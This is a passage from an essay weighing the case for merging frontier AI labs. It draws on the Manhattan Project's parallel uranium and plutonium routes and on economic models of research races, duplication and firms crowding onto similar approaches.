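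Scherer added two drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Parallel teams spread the best engineers thinly, and he knew of many cases where he would rather have put most of them on one approach. The six-path example ignores this, since it gives every path the same 30% chance however many there are. The example would also be wrong if the paths had to divide a fixed stock of chips. The second drawback is that managers have to compare the alternatives, and Scherer had seen project groups break down because they had too many to evaluate. He thought decentralizing the decisions might avoid that. Rival labs already make their decisions separately.

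### Recognizing the winner

Klein and Scherer also disagreed about how easy it is to pick a winner. Klein observed that the jet engines that won competitions almost always beat the losers in every important respect, so the choice was simple after testing. Scherer thought that competing designs usually have different advantages, and that managers need time to decide between them.

In the bell-curve example, unreliable test scores reduce the gain from making several attempts. Suppose a team picks the best-scoring of four attempts, but the scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, where 1 would mean that they rank the attempts perfectly and 0 that they are useless. The expected gain falls by half, from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.51. That is less than the gain from two attempts with a perfect test, so a project may do better to spend money on testing than on another approach.

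### Keeping the paths independent

Correlation between the attempts reduces the benefit in a similar way. If four attempts have a correlation of 0.75 because the teams share methods and assumptions, the best of the four is again only 0.51 standard deviations above the mean. In the dartboard simulation, Scherer assumed that each throw was independent, and he warns that this assumption fails if one organization runs all the trials but favors certain broad approaches. Its darts would then land on the same cells more often, and the same budget would yield less.

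He had made the point more bluntly in 1966, when he wrote that parallel efforts inside one organization tend to follow "a fairly narrow conceptual line favored by the organization's professional leaders". His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on one way of protecting a warhead during reentry, a heat sink that absorbs the heat. Scherer doesn't count how often this happens, so this is an experienced observer's judgment. Still, it points to a drawback of consolidation that the six-path calculation leaves out. A single program can avoid the surplus paths that competitors start and schedule the rest in sensible rounds, but its six paths may be less independent than six chosen by different people.

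Comanor and Scherer cite data showing that drug companies run few parallel programs of their own, so most parallel work happens because different companies pursue the same goal. They argue that mergers put some of this useful work at risk. Merging AI labs could have the same effect if each lab relies on its rivals to try approaches it has passed over.

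## The Manhattan Project's parallel methods and bomb designs

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of one organization pursuing several approaches at once. Nelson used it in 1959 to illustrate parallel development, and Lenfle returned to it because he thought Nelson and later writers had missed part of what happened. The project's leaders considered five main ways of making the explosive material for an atomic bomb and built two kinds of bomb. They ran the search as a single program, under one general, with the president's backing and almost unlimited money. Even so, they gave up on two of the five methods early, and one was revived in 1944 through the work of a Navy scientist.

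### The two problems

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further atoms. The project first had to obtain enough fissile material, which can sustain such a reaction, and then find a way to bring it together fast enough to explode. The basic physics was public by 1940. But Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the government's 1945 report on the project, said the theory was full of unverified assumptions and that equally able physicists often made conflicting predictions.

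Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb can use. The two are chemically identical, so separation methods have to exploit the difference of about 1% in their masses. In the electromagnetic method, magnets bend a beam of electrically charged uranium, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward. In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound fills a narrow column between a hot wall and a cool one, and the lighter molecules collect near the hot wall.

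The fifth method avoids isotope separation. Uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. A history of Los Alamos that Lenfle quotes calls the uncertainties of the two materials complementary. Scientists knew uranium-235 fairly well but found it very hard to separate, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. Trouble with one material was therefore little evidence of trouble with the other, so they count as separate approaches. Both still depended on the assumption that a chain reaction would run far enough before the heat blew the material apart.

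The second problem, assembly, had two serious answers. The gun design fires one piece of fissile material down a barrel into another. The implosion design surrounds a ball of the material with explosives that squeeze it from all sides. J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, discussed both designs and some less promising ideas, all still untried, with other physicists at Berkeley in July 1942.

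### Why the leaders kept every method in 1942

In the spring of 1942 James Conant, the project's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that five methods would enter very expensive pilot-plant development within six months. He thought all five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make one of them six months or a year slower than another. He warned that dropping some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

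Lenfle quotes this letter twice, both times from Nelson, but dates it May 14 in one place and April 14 in the other. May is more plausible, because Conant then had a meeting coming up on May 23 where the heads of the research programs took up the same question. The order of events is the same either way. Lenfle also describes the five methods as ways of separating uranium, but they probably included reactors. *Interview with Dr. James Conant* records that when the journalist Stephane Groueff went through the surviving papers with Conant in 1965, they counted the centrifuge, diffusion, electromagnetic separation and reactors. Groueff connected the fifth method with a heavy-water reactor.

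Conant's argument was about speed. He thought several methods would probably work eventually and didn't want to pick a slow one. As an invented example, suppose each method's delay is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months. The average delay is then six months for a method chosen at random, four for the faster of two, three for the fastest of three, and two for the fastest of five. Conant wrote that a delay of three months "might be fatal" if Germany was also building a bomb, so saving a few months could seem worth almost any expense.

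Hershberg's biography of Conant, excerpted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Conant & the Bomb*, describes the choice he faced after the May meeting. The participants guessed that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, which proved far too optimistic, but could not agree on the best method. Conant could ask for what he called a "Napoleonic" program on all fronts, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, or back one method and risk getting no bomb at all. He recommended continuing with four methods: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and plutonium. Bush passed his reasoning almost word for word to Roosevelt, who approved on June 17.

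Conant's main reason for backing several methods at once was fear of Germany, but he also admitted to Bush that he was worried about the scientists' reactions. Unless he gave "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions", he expected disheartened scientists to complain to the country's leading physicists or even to the public. The politics of the research groups therefore partly explain the number of methods. Several of the groups had started work before the Army took over, and each had a prominent scientist to defend it. Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey, who led competing efforts, also sat on the panel that recommended the program.

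Conant insisted to Groueff in 1965 that the panel had made the recommendation, that he hadn't voted, and that the recommendation was conditional on urgency, which only the president could judge. But he also said repeatedly that he remembered nothing about the meeting, so his account is weaker evidence than the documents Hershberg used. In both versions, the division of labor was unusual, with rival scientists proposing the methods, a small committee weighing them, and one politician deciding whether to pay for them all.

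### Pruning the list and building the rest

The project soon narrowed its choice of methods. In late October 1942 Conant told Bush that the centrifuge had proved the "weakest horse" and that the project could drop it, though the people working on it kept trying to revive it. The project's leaders also passed over thermal diffusion that year because they thought it would take too long to contribute much.

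Plutonium research survived a skeptical review. Conant suspected that Compton's group at the University of Chicago cared as much about nuclear power as about a bomb. He was also bothered by planning around an element that nobody had produced in visible amounts. In November he received conflicting estimates of how pure the plutonium had to be and ordered a review of the whole Chicago program. When Compton wrote that now was the time for faith, Conant answered that the project needed works instead. Weeks later, in December, a team in Compton's group led by Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

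General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, had taken over the project in September. On October 5 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need, expecting an answer like 25% or 50%. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so if they said a hundred pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from ten to a thousand. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

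He concluded that he had to go ahead anyway. That month he made it a rule to "build both" when one method was good and another was merely promising. He said that time mattered more than money and that plants took time to build. By November the leaders had decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to full-scale plants. At Hanford, Washington, the chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium works while scientists were still doing the research behind it.

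### What the routes cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending at each site up to the end of 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) calculated the shares in the last column from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history and included the cost of the bombers and their crews in the total.

| Site | Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
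|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 26% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 24% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
| Hanford | Plutonium from reactors | $390 million | 20% |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Test plant for plutonium | $27 million | 1% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design and assembly | $74 million | 4% |

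The two large uranium plants accounted for half of the program's cost. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A planner who had known this in 1942 could have saved more than a billion dollars by building only Hanford, but plutonium was then the method Conant doubted most.

Groves's approach differed from Nelson's later advice to start several methods cheaply and drop the weaker ones. The uranium plants had no cheap early stage because the leaders had skipped the pilot plants. According to Ord, 89% of the cost of K-25 went into building it, so the project had spent most of the money before it knew how well the plant would run. Los Alamos studied gun and implosion designs and a possible hydrogen bomb in parallel for less than a sixth of the cost of either large uranium plant.

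The expense was small by wartime standards. Ord puts the program's cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about nine days of American war spending. Y-12 cost a little more than two days of spending, so shortening the war by three days would have covered its cost. These figures don't account for shortages of workers, materials and scientists. Conant told Groueff that the whole effort depended on getting top priority for workers and materials, which meant taking them from other parts of the war effort, and that officials fought over this until the end. Scientists were also scarce because radar and other projects needed them.

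### How plutonium ruled out the gun

Los Alamos began work in New Mexico in the spring of 1943. Oppenheimer made the gun-type bomb his first priority because it drew on long experience with artillery. He concentrated on a gun for plutonium, the less familiar material, since a design that worked for plutonium would also work for uranium with minor changes. A small group studied implosion as a backup. An even smaller group studied the "Super", a hydrogen bomb, which he never expected to have ready during the war.

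The backup turned out to be essential. A gun bomb works only if its two pieces meet before a stray neutron starts the chain reaction. Some atoms split on their own and release such neutrons, and if too many do, the reaction begins early and the bomb fizzles. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the test reactor at Oak Ridge and found that its atoms split on their own five times as often as those in an earlier sample from a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) in Berkeley. Ord explains that plutonium made in a reactor contains a second isotope, plutonium-240, which was practically impossible to remove.

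The measurements had not changed by July, and Groves and Oppenheimer accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. The uranium plants were far behind schedule, so there was almost no uranium-235 for the uranium gun, and Hanford was going to produce plutonium for which no proven bomb design existed.

Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in about two weeks. He moved most of its people from the gun to implosion and set up committees to coordinate the work. The uranium gun was by then largely an engineering job. In case the new results were wrong, he proposed in a July 18 letter to Groves that the laboratory start closing the plutonium gun program at once, but stay able to restart it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month's work.

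Implosion raised problems that most nuclear physicists had never studied. The explosives had to squeeze the plutonium perfectly evenly, which nobody had ever done. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the scientists lacked an adequate theory, suitable instruments and an existing organization to run the experiments. Los Alamos studied each question with several overlapping methods at once. It fixed the design around the end of February 1945, and Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium for a test, which succeeded in New Mexico on July 16. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

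Because a small group had kept working on implosion, Oppenheimer had something to expand when the plutonium gun failed. But implosion had also received only limited support for more than a year while the laboratory pursued a gun design that could not work. Ord suggests that if the scientists had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem earlier, implosion might have looked so hard that they would have abandoned plutonium altogether, so their ignorance may have helped them. Nobody can test this, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that earlier information always improves the choice between approaches.

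### How thermal diffusion came back

Thermal diffusion had been available from the beginning. The physicist Philip Abelson experimented with it at the National Bureau of Standards, where the government's Uranium Committee evaluated it in 1940. In 1941 he moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, which gave him more support. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant* includes Abelson's recollection that Ross Gunn, a Navy scientist, brought him there because Gunn believed the future of submarines lay in nuclear propulsion. The Navy funded the work for its own reasons and didn't need the method to win the race for a bomb.

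According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Bush and Conant received reports on Abelson's research in the summer of 1942 and judged the method too slow. Bush visited him in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to increase its support. A review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, which scientists understood better. Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's progress.

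By the spring of 1944 both large uranium plants were in trouble. Abelson, who was building a 100-column thermal diffusion plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, told Oppenheimer about his progress. Oppenheimer then wrote to Groves, suggesting that although thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, it could supply Y-12 with slightly enriched uranium to use instead of natural uranium. OSTI dates the letter to late April, while Lenfle, who relies on Groves's memoir, puts the suggestion in June.

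The review had asked whether thermal diffusion could replace gaseous diffusion, which it could not. Oppenheimer asked whether it could do the first part of the enrichment. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to a little under 0.9% uranium-235 increases the amount of that isotope in each ton of feed by nearly a quarter. Y-12 could process only a limited amount of material a day, so richer feed meant more output from the same machines.

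Groves sent a group to Philadelphia and approved the plant, S-50, in late June. K-25's power station could supply the steam, since it was almost finished while K-25 itself was not. Groves gave the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson ninety days to bring a plant of 2,142 columns into operation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant* notes that 21 firms turned down the work, which required columns 48 feet high made to exacting specifications. S-50 cost about 3% as much as K-25.

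The committee in charge of production then worked out how to link the plants. S-50 first fed Y-12 directly, and K-25 did the same when it began producing in January 1945. In February the committee predicted that the best sequence would run from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12, and K-25's performance confirmed this prediction in April. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also credits Nichols, who coordinated the complicated schedule for moving uranium between the plants. S-50 was only part of the reason the uranium route recovered, since better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12 also raised output that winter.

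EECAP's *Oak Ridge Thermal Diffusion Plant* explains that S-50 closed in September 1945 because gaseous diffusion was more efficient. Lenfle thinks the decision to feed one process into another very probably saved the uranium path. OSTI is more cautious, noting that even with S-50 running, nobody could be sure of having enough uranium before the war ended. The first bomb to explode, in the July 1945 test, used plutonium, so without S-50 the project would probably have had fewer bombs that summer, but it would still have had one.

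### Combining the methods as well as racing them

Lenfle divides the project's history into three periods. From 1942 until mid-1944, its leaders treated the methods as competitors. Plutonium was the backup for uranium, gaseous diffusion competed with electromagnetic separation, and implosion was the backup for the gun design. The project reached a crisis in 1944 because this pure competition had produced no complete route to a bomb, and the leaders reorganized their whole set of approaches until February 1945. In the last six months, they finished the designs and prepared the attacks.

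Earlier writers on parallel projects saw the manager's task as choosing one solution from a list fixed at the start. Lenfle identifies three other things that managers did in the middle period of the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer moved people from one approach to another, while Groves combined competing approaches and brought back one that the project had discarded. Lenfle therefore sees parallel work as valuable partly because it gives managers approaches to recombine when their plans fail.

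Whether alternatives can be combined depends on technical conditions. The project could combine its uranium methods because each produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment, and a plant could use feed regardless of how it had been made. Ord adds that each process was most efficient at a different level. The project could not combine uranium and plutonium in this way, so it had to carry both to completion. Lenfle suggests that the more a system consists of separate parts with clearly defined connections, the more a manager gains from combining alternatives.

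The leaders also needed authority over the whole effort and knowledge of all its parts. Separate contractors ran the plants at Oak Ridge, and Groves could order them to pass uranium to one another. Rival owners could in principle have sold partly enriched uranium to one another, but they would first have had to learn what each other's plants could do, then agree on a price while competing to finish first.

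Lenfle's study draws on existing histories of a single project, and he picked the episodes that bear on his theory. It can therefore show that managers are able to combine parallel approaches, but not how often they do it or whether most directors would notice the chance to.

### How well a single program kept its options open

The scale of what Groves built is the strongest evidence that one program can explore widely. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before the government committed itself in 1942, according to Ord, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. That single commitment paid for two uranium plants, a plutonium works and several bomb designs, most of them before anyone knew whether they would work. No group of universities or companies was likely to finance them all.

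The Manhattan Project did worse at choosing which methods to drop. It abandoned the centrifuge, which turned out to be the best way of separating uranium. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the centrifuge work, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord reports that the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering. He thinks the wartime teams failed mainly because they committed too quickly to a basic design and then only adjusted its details. The project's leaders were choosing for speed, though, and a method that might have worked by 1950 would not have helped them.

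More organizations would not necessarily have saved the centrifuge. The American, British and Soviet programs all made the mistake of abandoning it, and their decisions were correlated because their teams met the same practical difficulties.

Outsiders corrected the American program more than once. For two years it did not consider a bomb that used fast neutrons, until British scientists explained that a slow-neutron bomb would blow itself apart before the reaction had finished. The British had already sent Washington their main report, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. Britain and the Navy had their own budgets and reasons to continue, so a central committee that ignored them could not stop their work.

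These rescues are evidence that a single program can need outside help, but they are weaker evidence for commercial rivalry. Britain was an ally that wanted the Americans to have its results, and Abelson told Oppenheimer about his plant even though Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project. A competing company would have had good reason to keep such results to itself. The most helpful arrangement was separate funding for scientists who were willing to share their work.

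The project also restricted communication among its own people through compartmentalization, a policy under which nobody was supposed to ask about work they didn't need to know about. Conant told Groueff that he and Richard Tolman, another scientific adviser, were the only scientists who could visit every site after Groves took over. Los Alamos was an exception because it held a weekly colloquium for all its scientific staff. Lenfle reports that Groves tolerated the meeting more for morale than for the information it spread. In a consolidated AI program on a secure site, the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants from a merger could likewise prevent some of the sharing that makes a merger attractive.

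A modern director might also have less freedom than Groves had. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper Lenfle co-wrote, which found that the bomb's managers broke the usual rule of finishing and approving each phase before starting the next. Experienced project managers reacted with distaste when Lenfle and his co-author told them the full story in seminars. An agency that had to justify every dollar in advance might have refused to build both K-25 and Y-12, and would probably have refused S-50 too, since the project had already rejected thermal diffusion.

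### How closely the goal resembles AI research

Ord wrote his study partly with AI in mind, but he warns readers to treat it as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". Several features of the bomb project have no clear match in AI research, including its goal. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and uranium-235 from any plant is the same substance, so Groves could compare methods by how much material each would deliver and when. AGI has no such test, and the US-China commission's definition leaves a lot of room to argue about whether a particular system matches people in every cognitive domain. The director of a consolidated AI program would therefore find it harder to tell which approach was ahead and to decide which to drop.

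Physics also supplied most of the options. Scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium isotopes by 1941, so Conant could choose which to fund from a short list. Nobody has a comparable list of routes to AGI, and the best route may not have been thought of yet. If thinking of approaches is harder than choosing among them, the number of people who can start work without permission matters more. The Manhattan Project offers little evidence on this, because its methods came mostly from research that university and government scientists had begun before Groves arrived.

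The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. Groves knew that a bomb was possible in principle but not how much material it needed, and implosion had no adequate theory when Oppenheimer committed the laboratory to it. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* argues that the Manhattan Project differed in this respect even from the Navy's successful Polaris missile program, whose managers could concentrate on controlling the design process. The bomb fell somewhere between routine engineering and open-ended research.

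The balance between research and construction also differed. Ord separates progress into "insight", which depends on a few very talented people, and "grind", which money and ordinary labor can supply. Scientific work made up about 8% of the bomb's cost, and most of the rest went to building and running plants. Large clusters and final training runs are mostly grind, and a state could pay for them much as it paid for K-25. Choosing a training recipe depends more on insight. Ord thinks the implosion bomb probably couldn't have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, and no budget could have produced substitutes for them during the war.

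A merger of today's leading AI labs would differ from the Manhattan Project, which brought thousands of scientists into a field that had few people and little money. The labs already employ many of the field's best researchers and spend heavily, so merging them would mostly rearrange people and chips already at work. A state could add money and give the work priority without a merger, and the large increase in resources was probably a bigger reason for the bomb's success than having one general in charge.

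The comparison holds best for Lenfle's point about combining methods. Many improvements to a language model can be used together. A better filter for training text, for example, can often be used with a new optimizer, much as S-50 could feed Y-12. If rival labs each keep one such improvement secret, no model gets both until the knowledge leaks, whereas a merged program could try them together within weeks. Other choices exclude each other, as the gun and implosion did for a given piece of plutonium. A program would then have to fund both or give one up, and its director would be as likely as Conant to misjudge which approach was slower.

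## Why competing firms duplicate work and crowd onto the same approach

Groves could decide how many methods the country paid for because every team answered to him, but nobody has that power over an industry. Each company decides for itself whether to join a race and which approach to take, and it considers only its own chance of winning. As a result, too many firms may enter the same race and choose approaches that are too similar.

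### Too many entrants

In the earlier six-path example, success is worth 100, and each attempt costs 5 and has an independent 30% chance of success. A single planner would pay for six attempts. Now suppose a different firm makes each attempt, and the firms that succeed split the 100 equally. With *n* firms, each expects to receive 100 × (1 − 0.7^*n*) ÷ *n*. Firms enter as long as this exceeds the cost of 5.

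| Firms | What each firm expects to receive | What the last firm adds to the total | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 5.04 | 58.2 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 3.5 | 56.8 |
| 12 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 38.6 |
| 19 | 5.26 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 4.996 | 0.03 | −0.1 |

The seventh firm enters because it expects to receive 13.1 for an outlay of 5, but it adds only 3.5 to the expected value of the whole effort. The other 9.6 comes from the six firms already in the race, each of which now expects 1.6 less. No entrant has a reason to count the losses it imposes on the others, so firms keep entering until there are 19, which together spend 95 to win a prize of 100. Economists call this rent dissipation, because competition uses up almost all of the prize's value.

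A larger prize greatly increases excess entry. If success is worth 1,000, a planner would fund 12 attempts, but 199 firms would enter. Higher costs reduce the excess. If the prize is 100 and each attempt costs 20, a planner would fund two attempts and three firms would enter. Frontier AI combines an enormous prize with a very high cost of entry, so the small number of labs is weak evidence that the industry avoids the problem. The excess may instead show up in the size of the labs' budgets.

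Pankaj Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* makes the general argument that competition can lead firms to put too many resources into research. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which each firm's investment gives it a certain chance of success per month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In this model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but still more than would be best for society. If the first dollars of research bring increasing returns, free entry also produces too many firms.

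A calculation shows how a race rewards firms for more than they contribute. Suppose one lab working alone would need two years on average, with the same chance of success every month. Four such labs would average six months to the first success, and five would average 4.8 months. If the prize loses value at 10% a year, the 1.2 months saved by the fifth lab raise the prize's expected value by less than 1% of its full worth, but that lab expects to collect 19% of that full worth. If the prize loses value ten times as fast, the fifth lab adds nearly 5% and expects to collect 14%. A government that feared delay as much as Conant did would therefore see less waste in the extra lab, though still some.

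A 1980 article by Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also found that free entry can lead to the wrong number of parallel teams. Dasgupta and Maskin were dissatisfied with this early work because it assumed that firms' projects were either independent or perfectly correlated, so firms could not choose how similar their projects were. Their model fixed the number of firms at two and let the firms make that choice.

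Research has found that firms overspend even when no new competitors can enter. A firm that spends more improves its odds partly by taking the prize from its rival, which doesn't benefit society. If one firm has already invested heavily and will probably do well, a second heavy investment has little social value but may still be profitable for the firm making it.

### Two firms on one approach

Suppose that approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Every firm that chooses a working approach succeeds, and two winners split a prize of 1. If a firm copies a rival that has chosen A, the two split the prize half the time, so the firm expects to earn 0.25. If it chooses B instead, it wins the whole prize when only B works and half of it when both work. Its expected earnings are then 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225, so it does better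 by copying.

The rival faces the same choice, so both firms choose A. If A fails, which happens half the time, nobody succeeds. If one firm took B instead, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Moving to B would lower that firm's expected winnings by 0.025 but raise its rival's from 0.25 to 0.425. A merged company would collect both firms' winnings, so it would cover both approaches.

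The example holds even if both firms are careful and well informed. Both may know that B deserves a try, but each would prefer that the other tried it.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove a more general version, in which two firms choose among a continuous range of projects, and projects that are closer together are more likely to succeed or fail together. The firms choose projects that are too similar. If one firm moved away from its rival, the rival would be more likely to succeed when that firm failed. Society would benefit from the rival's success, but the firm that moved would earn nothing from it.

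The result depends on unusual projects being more expensive or less promising. When they are neither, the firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's model spread out as much as society would like. In the example, if B worked half the time like A, the second firm would earn 0.375 on B and only 0.25 by copying. It would choose B once B's chance of success passed one in three. Rivals therefore cover close substitutes on their own, but neglect approaches that are clearly worse than the favorite and still good enough to justify assigning a team.

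The number of firms also affects which approaches get tried. A third firm that faces two rivals on A would earn 0.167 by joining them and 0.2 on B, so it chooses B, and the chance of success rises to 0.65. If two of the three firms merged and ran one team, the industry would be back to two firms on A. If all three merged, the combined firm could run one team on each approach and save the cost of the third. In this example, partial consolidation produces the least variety. A full merger does as well as three rivals if its managers understand B's odds and are willing to pay for a team that will probably fail.

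Competing firms that choose similar projects may still choose risky ones, and Dasgupta and Maskin also find that, in many cases, they take too much risk. Suppose two firms have projects whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5, and the better project wins a prize equal to its quality. Each firm expects to earn 2.33. If one firm switches to a project whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 6, it expects to earn 2.61, a gain of 0.28, while its rival loses 0.06. Society benefits from the quality of the best result, which rises on average by only the difference, 0.22. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the firm would still choose it, but society would be worse off. Whether this tendency applies depends on how likely very good results are, but it is a reason to doubt that rivalry always favors the safe choice.

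Dasgupta and Maskin saw university scientists as the clearest case of researchers choosing overly similar projects. Scientists compete for credit, and the first to publish gets nearly all of it. Merging the AI labs into a state program would remove competition for customers, but the researchers would still care who made a discovery. A program that promoted only the winners could cause the same crowding among its own teams.

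### Crowding onto the most rewarding problems

Competition also affects which problems firms work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study an economy with a fixed number of researchers, so firms can do too much research in some areas but not too much overall. They find that competition puts too many researchers on problems with high expected returns, which they call hot, and too few on the rest. In AI, for example, every lab might try to improve its models' programming skills while a less lucrative ability gets little attention.

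In the simplest example, two researchers can each work on a problem worth 3 or a problem worth 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. With one round of research, working together on the valuable problem and splitting up are both worth 1.5. With two rounds, splitting up is slightly better, worth 2.55 instead of 2.50, because they can try the valuable problem again if it isn't solved in the first round. But if one researcher is working on the valuable problem, the other expects to earn 1.25 over the two rounds by joining and only about 0.90 by starting on the lesser problem, so both work on the valuable one.

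The size of the loss varies widely with the assumptions. Where researchers stay on one problem permanently, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation would yield at most about 20% more than the market does. The loss can be far greater when researchers move to a new problem after each discovery and moving is costly, because every time someone solves a crowded problem, everyone else working on it has to pay to move. With values based on estimates for patents and a moving cost of 1 million, the market delivers about 28% of the value of the best allocation. As the moving cost approaches zero, crowding increases and the figure falls to 17%. But if moving is free, the loss in this version of the model disappears. Hopenhayn and Squintani call the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and this sudden jump is another reason not to apply them to AI labs.

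In the model, firms duplicate work and crowd onto the same approach because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would hire the right number of researchers and would not rush. A consolidated program would in effect own every problem, but the planner in the model also knows what each one is worth, and the director of an AI program would have to guess.

### The duplication exponent

Growth economists represent the effect of overlapping research with a duplication exponent, often written λ (lambda). In Charles Jones's models, the flow of new ideas is proportional to research input raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the flow of new ideas, but if λ is 0.75, doubling research multiplies the flow by only 2^0.75 = 1.68, because some of the added researchers do what others are already doing.

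The exponent λ does not by itself show what a merger of AI labs would save. If λ is 0.75, five equal labs together produce 5^0.75 = 3.34 times as much as one, instead of five times as much. A supporter of consolidation could argue that a third of their effort is wasted and that a single program would recover it.

This doesn't follow, because an exponent below 1 can arise without any waste. In the six-path example, doubling the number of paths from three to six raises the chance of success from 65.7% to 88.2%. That is a 1.34-fold increase, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43, far below 0.75. Yet the paths were independent, a single planner chose them, and six was the best possible number. The exponent is low because a second success was worth nothing, and a merger can't change that. Output may also grow more slowly than input because the added researchers are less talented or because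 everyone has to wait for the same equipment.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's model gives a further reason for caution, because duplication in it can be severe even when a planner would gain nothing by moving researchers between problems. In the version where researchers stay on one problem, competition distributes them optimally if the chance of discovery rises as a power of the number of researchers, with the same exponent for every problem. Each added researcher then takes the same proportion of their reward from others whichever problem they join, so nobody has a distorted incentive to choose the hot problems.

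A merger would reduce some of the duplication that the exponent measures. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that competitors often have to go through the same intermediate steps and guard the results, so twice as many researchers don't make discoveries twice as fast. A single program could take each step once. The exponent describes only what happens as the number of researchers grows, so estimating the size of this saving would require comparing the same researchers working separately and together. The reorganization that Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman studied comes closer to that comparison, and its results were mixed.

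### What pushes rivals apart

The figure of 19 firms depends heavily on the assumption that winners split the prize. If two or more winners instead compete on price until none of them makes a profit, a firm earns the 100 only if it succeeds and every other firm fails. With *n* firms, each expects 100 × 0.3 × 0.7^(*n* − 1), the same amount that the last path adds in the planner's calculation. Six firms therefore enter, which is the number the planner would choose.

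*The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, reaches a similar result. In their model, the number of firms doesn't affect how many projects are run or how much effort goes into each, and the market does less research than society would want because a winner seldom captures the full value of its invention. If a sole winner could collect only 50 of the 100, four firms would enter and two worthwhile attempts would be missing. Whether rivalry among AI labs produces too much research or too little may therefore depend on their pricing. The calculation with 19 firms is the better guide if several labs with equally good models can all charge high prices, while Sah and Stiglitz's model is the better guide if customers switch to the cheapest.

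Price competition also encourages variety. In the example with approaches A and B, two winners each received half the prize. If competition left each with a quarter, copying A would be worth 0.125 and choosing B would be worth 0.1875, so the second firm would choose B. It would make this choice whenever each winner kept less than about 43% of the prize. In Dasgupta and Maskin's version, the bias toward similar projects also shrinks as sharing the win becomes less profitable relative to winning alone, but it never quite disappears.

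A firm may also gain by offering something different. If approach B leads to a model that appeals to other customers, its maker keeps more of the prize when A works too. Choosing B is better if each of two different winners earns more than two-thirds of what a sole winner would. Firms that are behind have a stronger reason to differ. If the rival on A is so far ahead that it will take the whole prize whenever A works, a firm that copies it earns nothing, while a firm that chooses B earns 0.15 on average, from the cases in which A fails. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model the firms start level, so this incentive is missing. It may be strong in AI, where some labs are well ahead of others, but only measurements of how similar the labs' work is can show whether it outweighs the incentive to choose the same approach.

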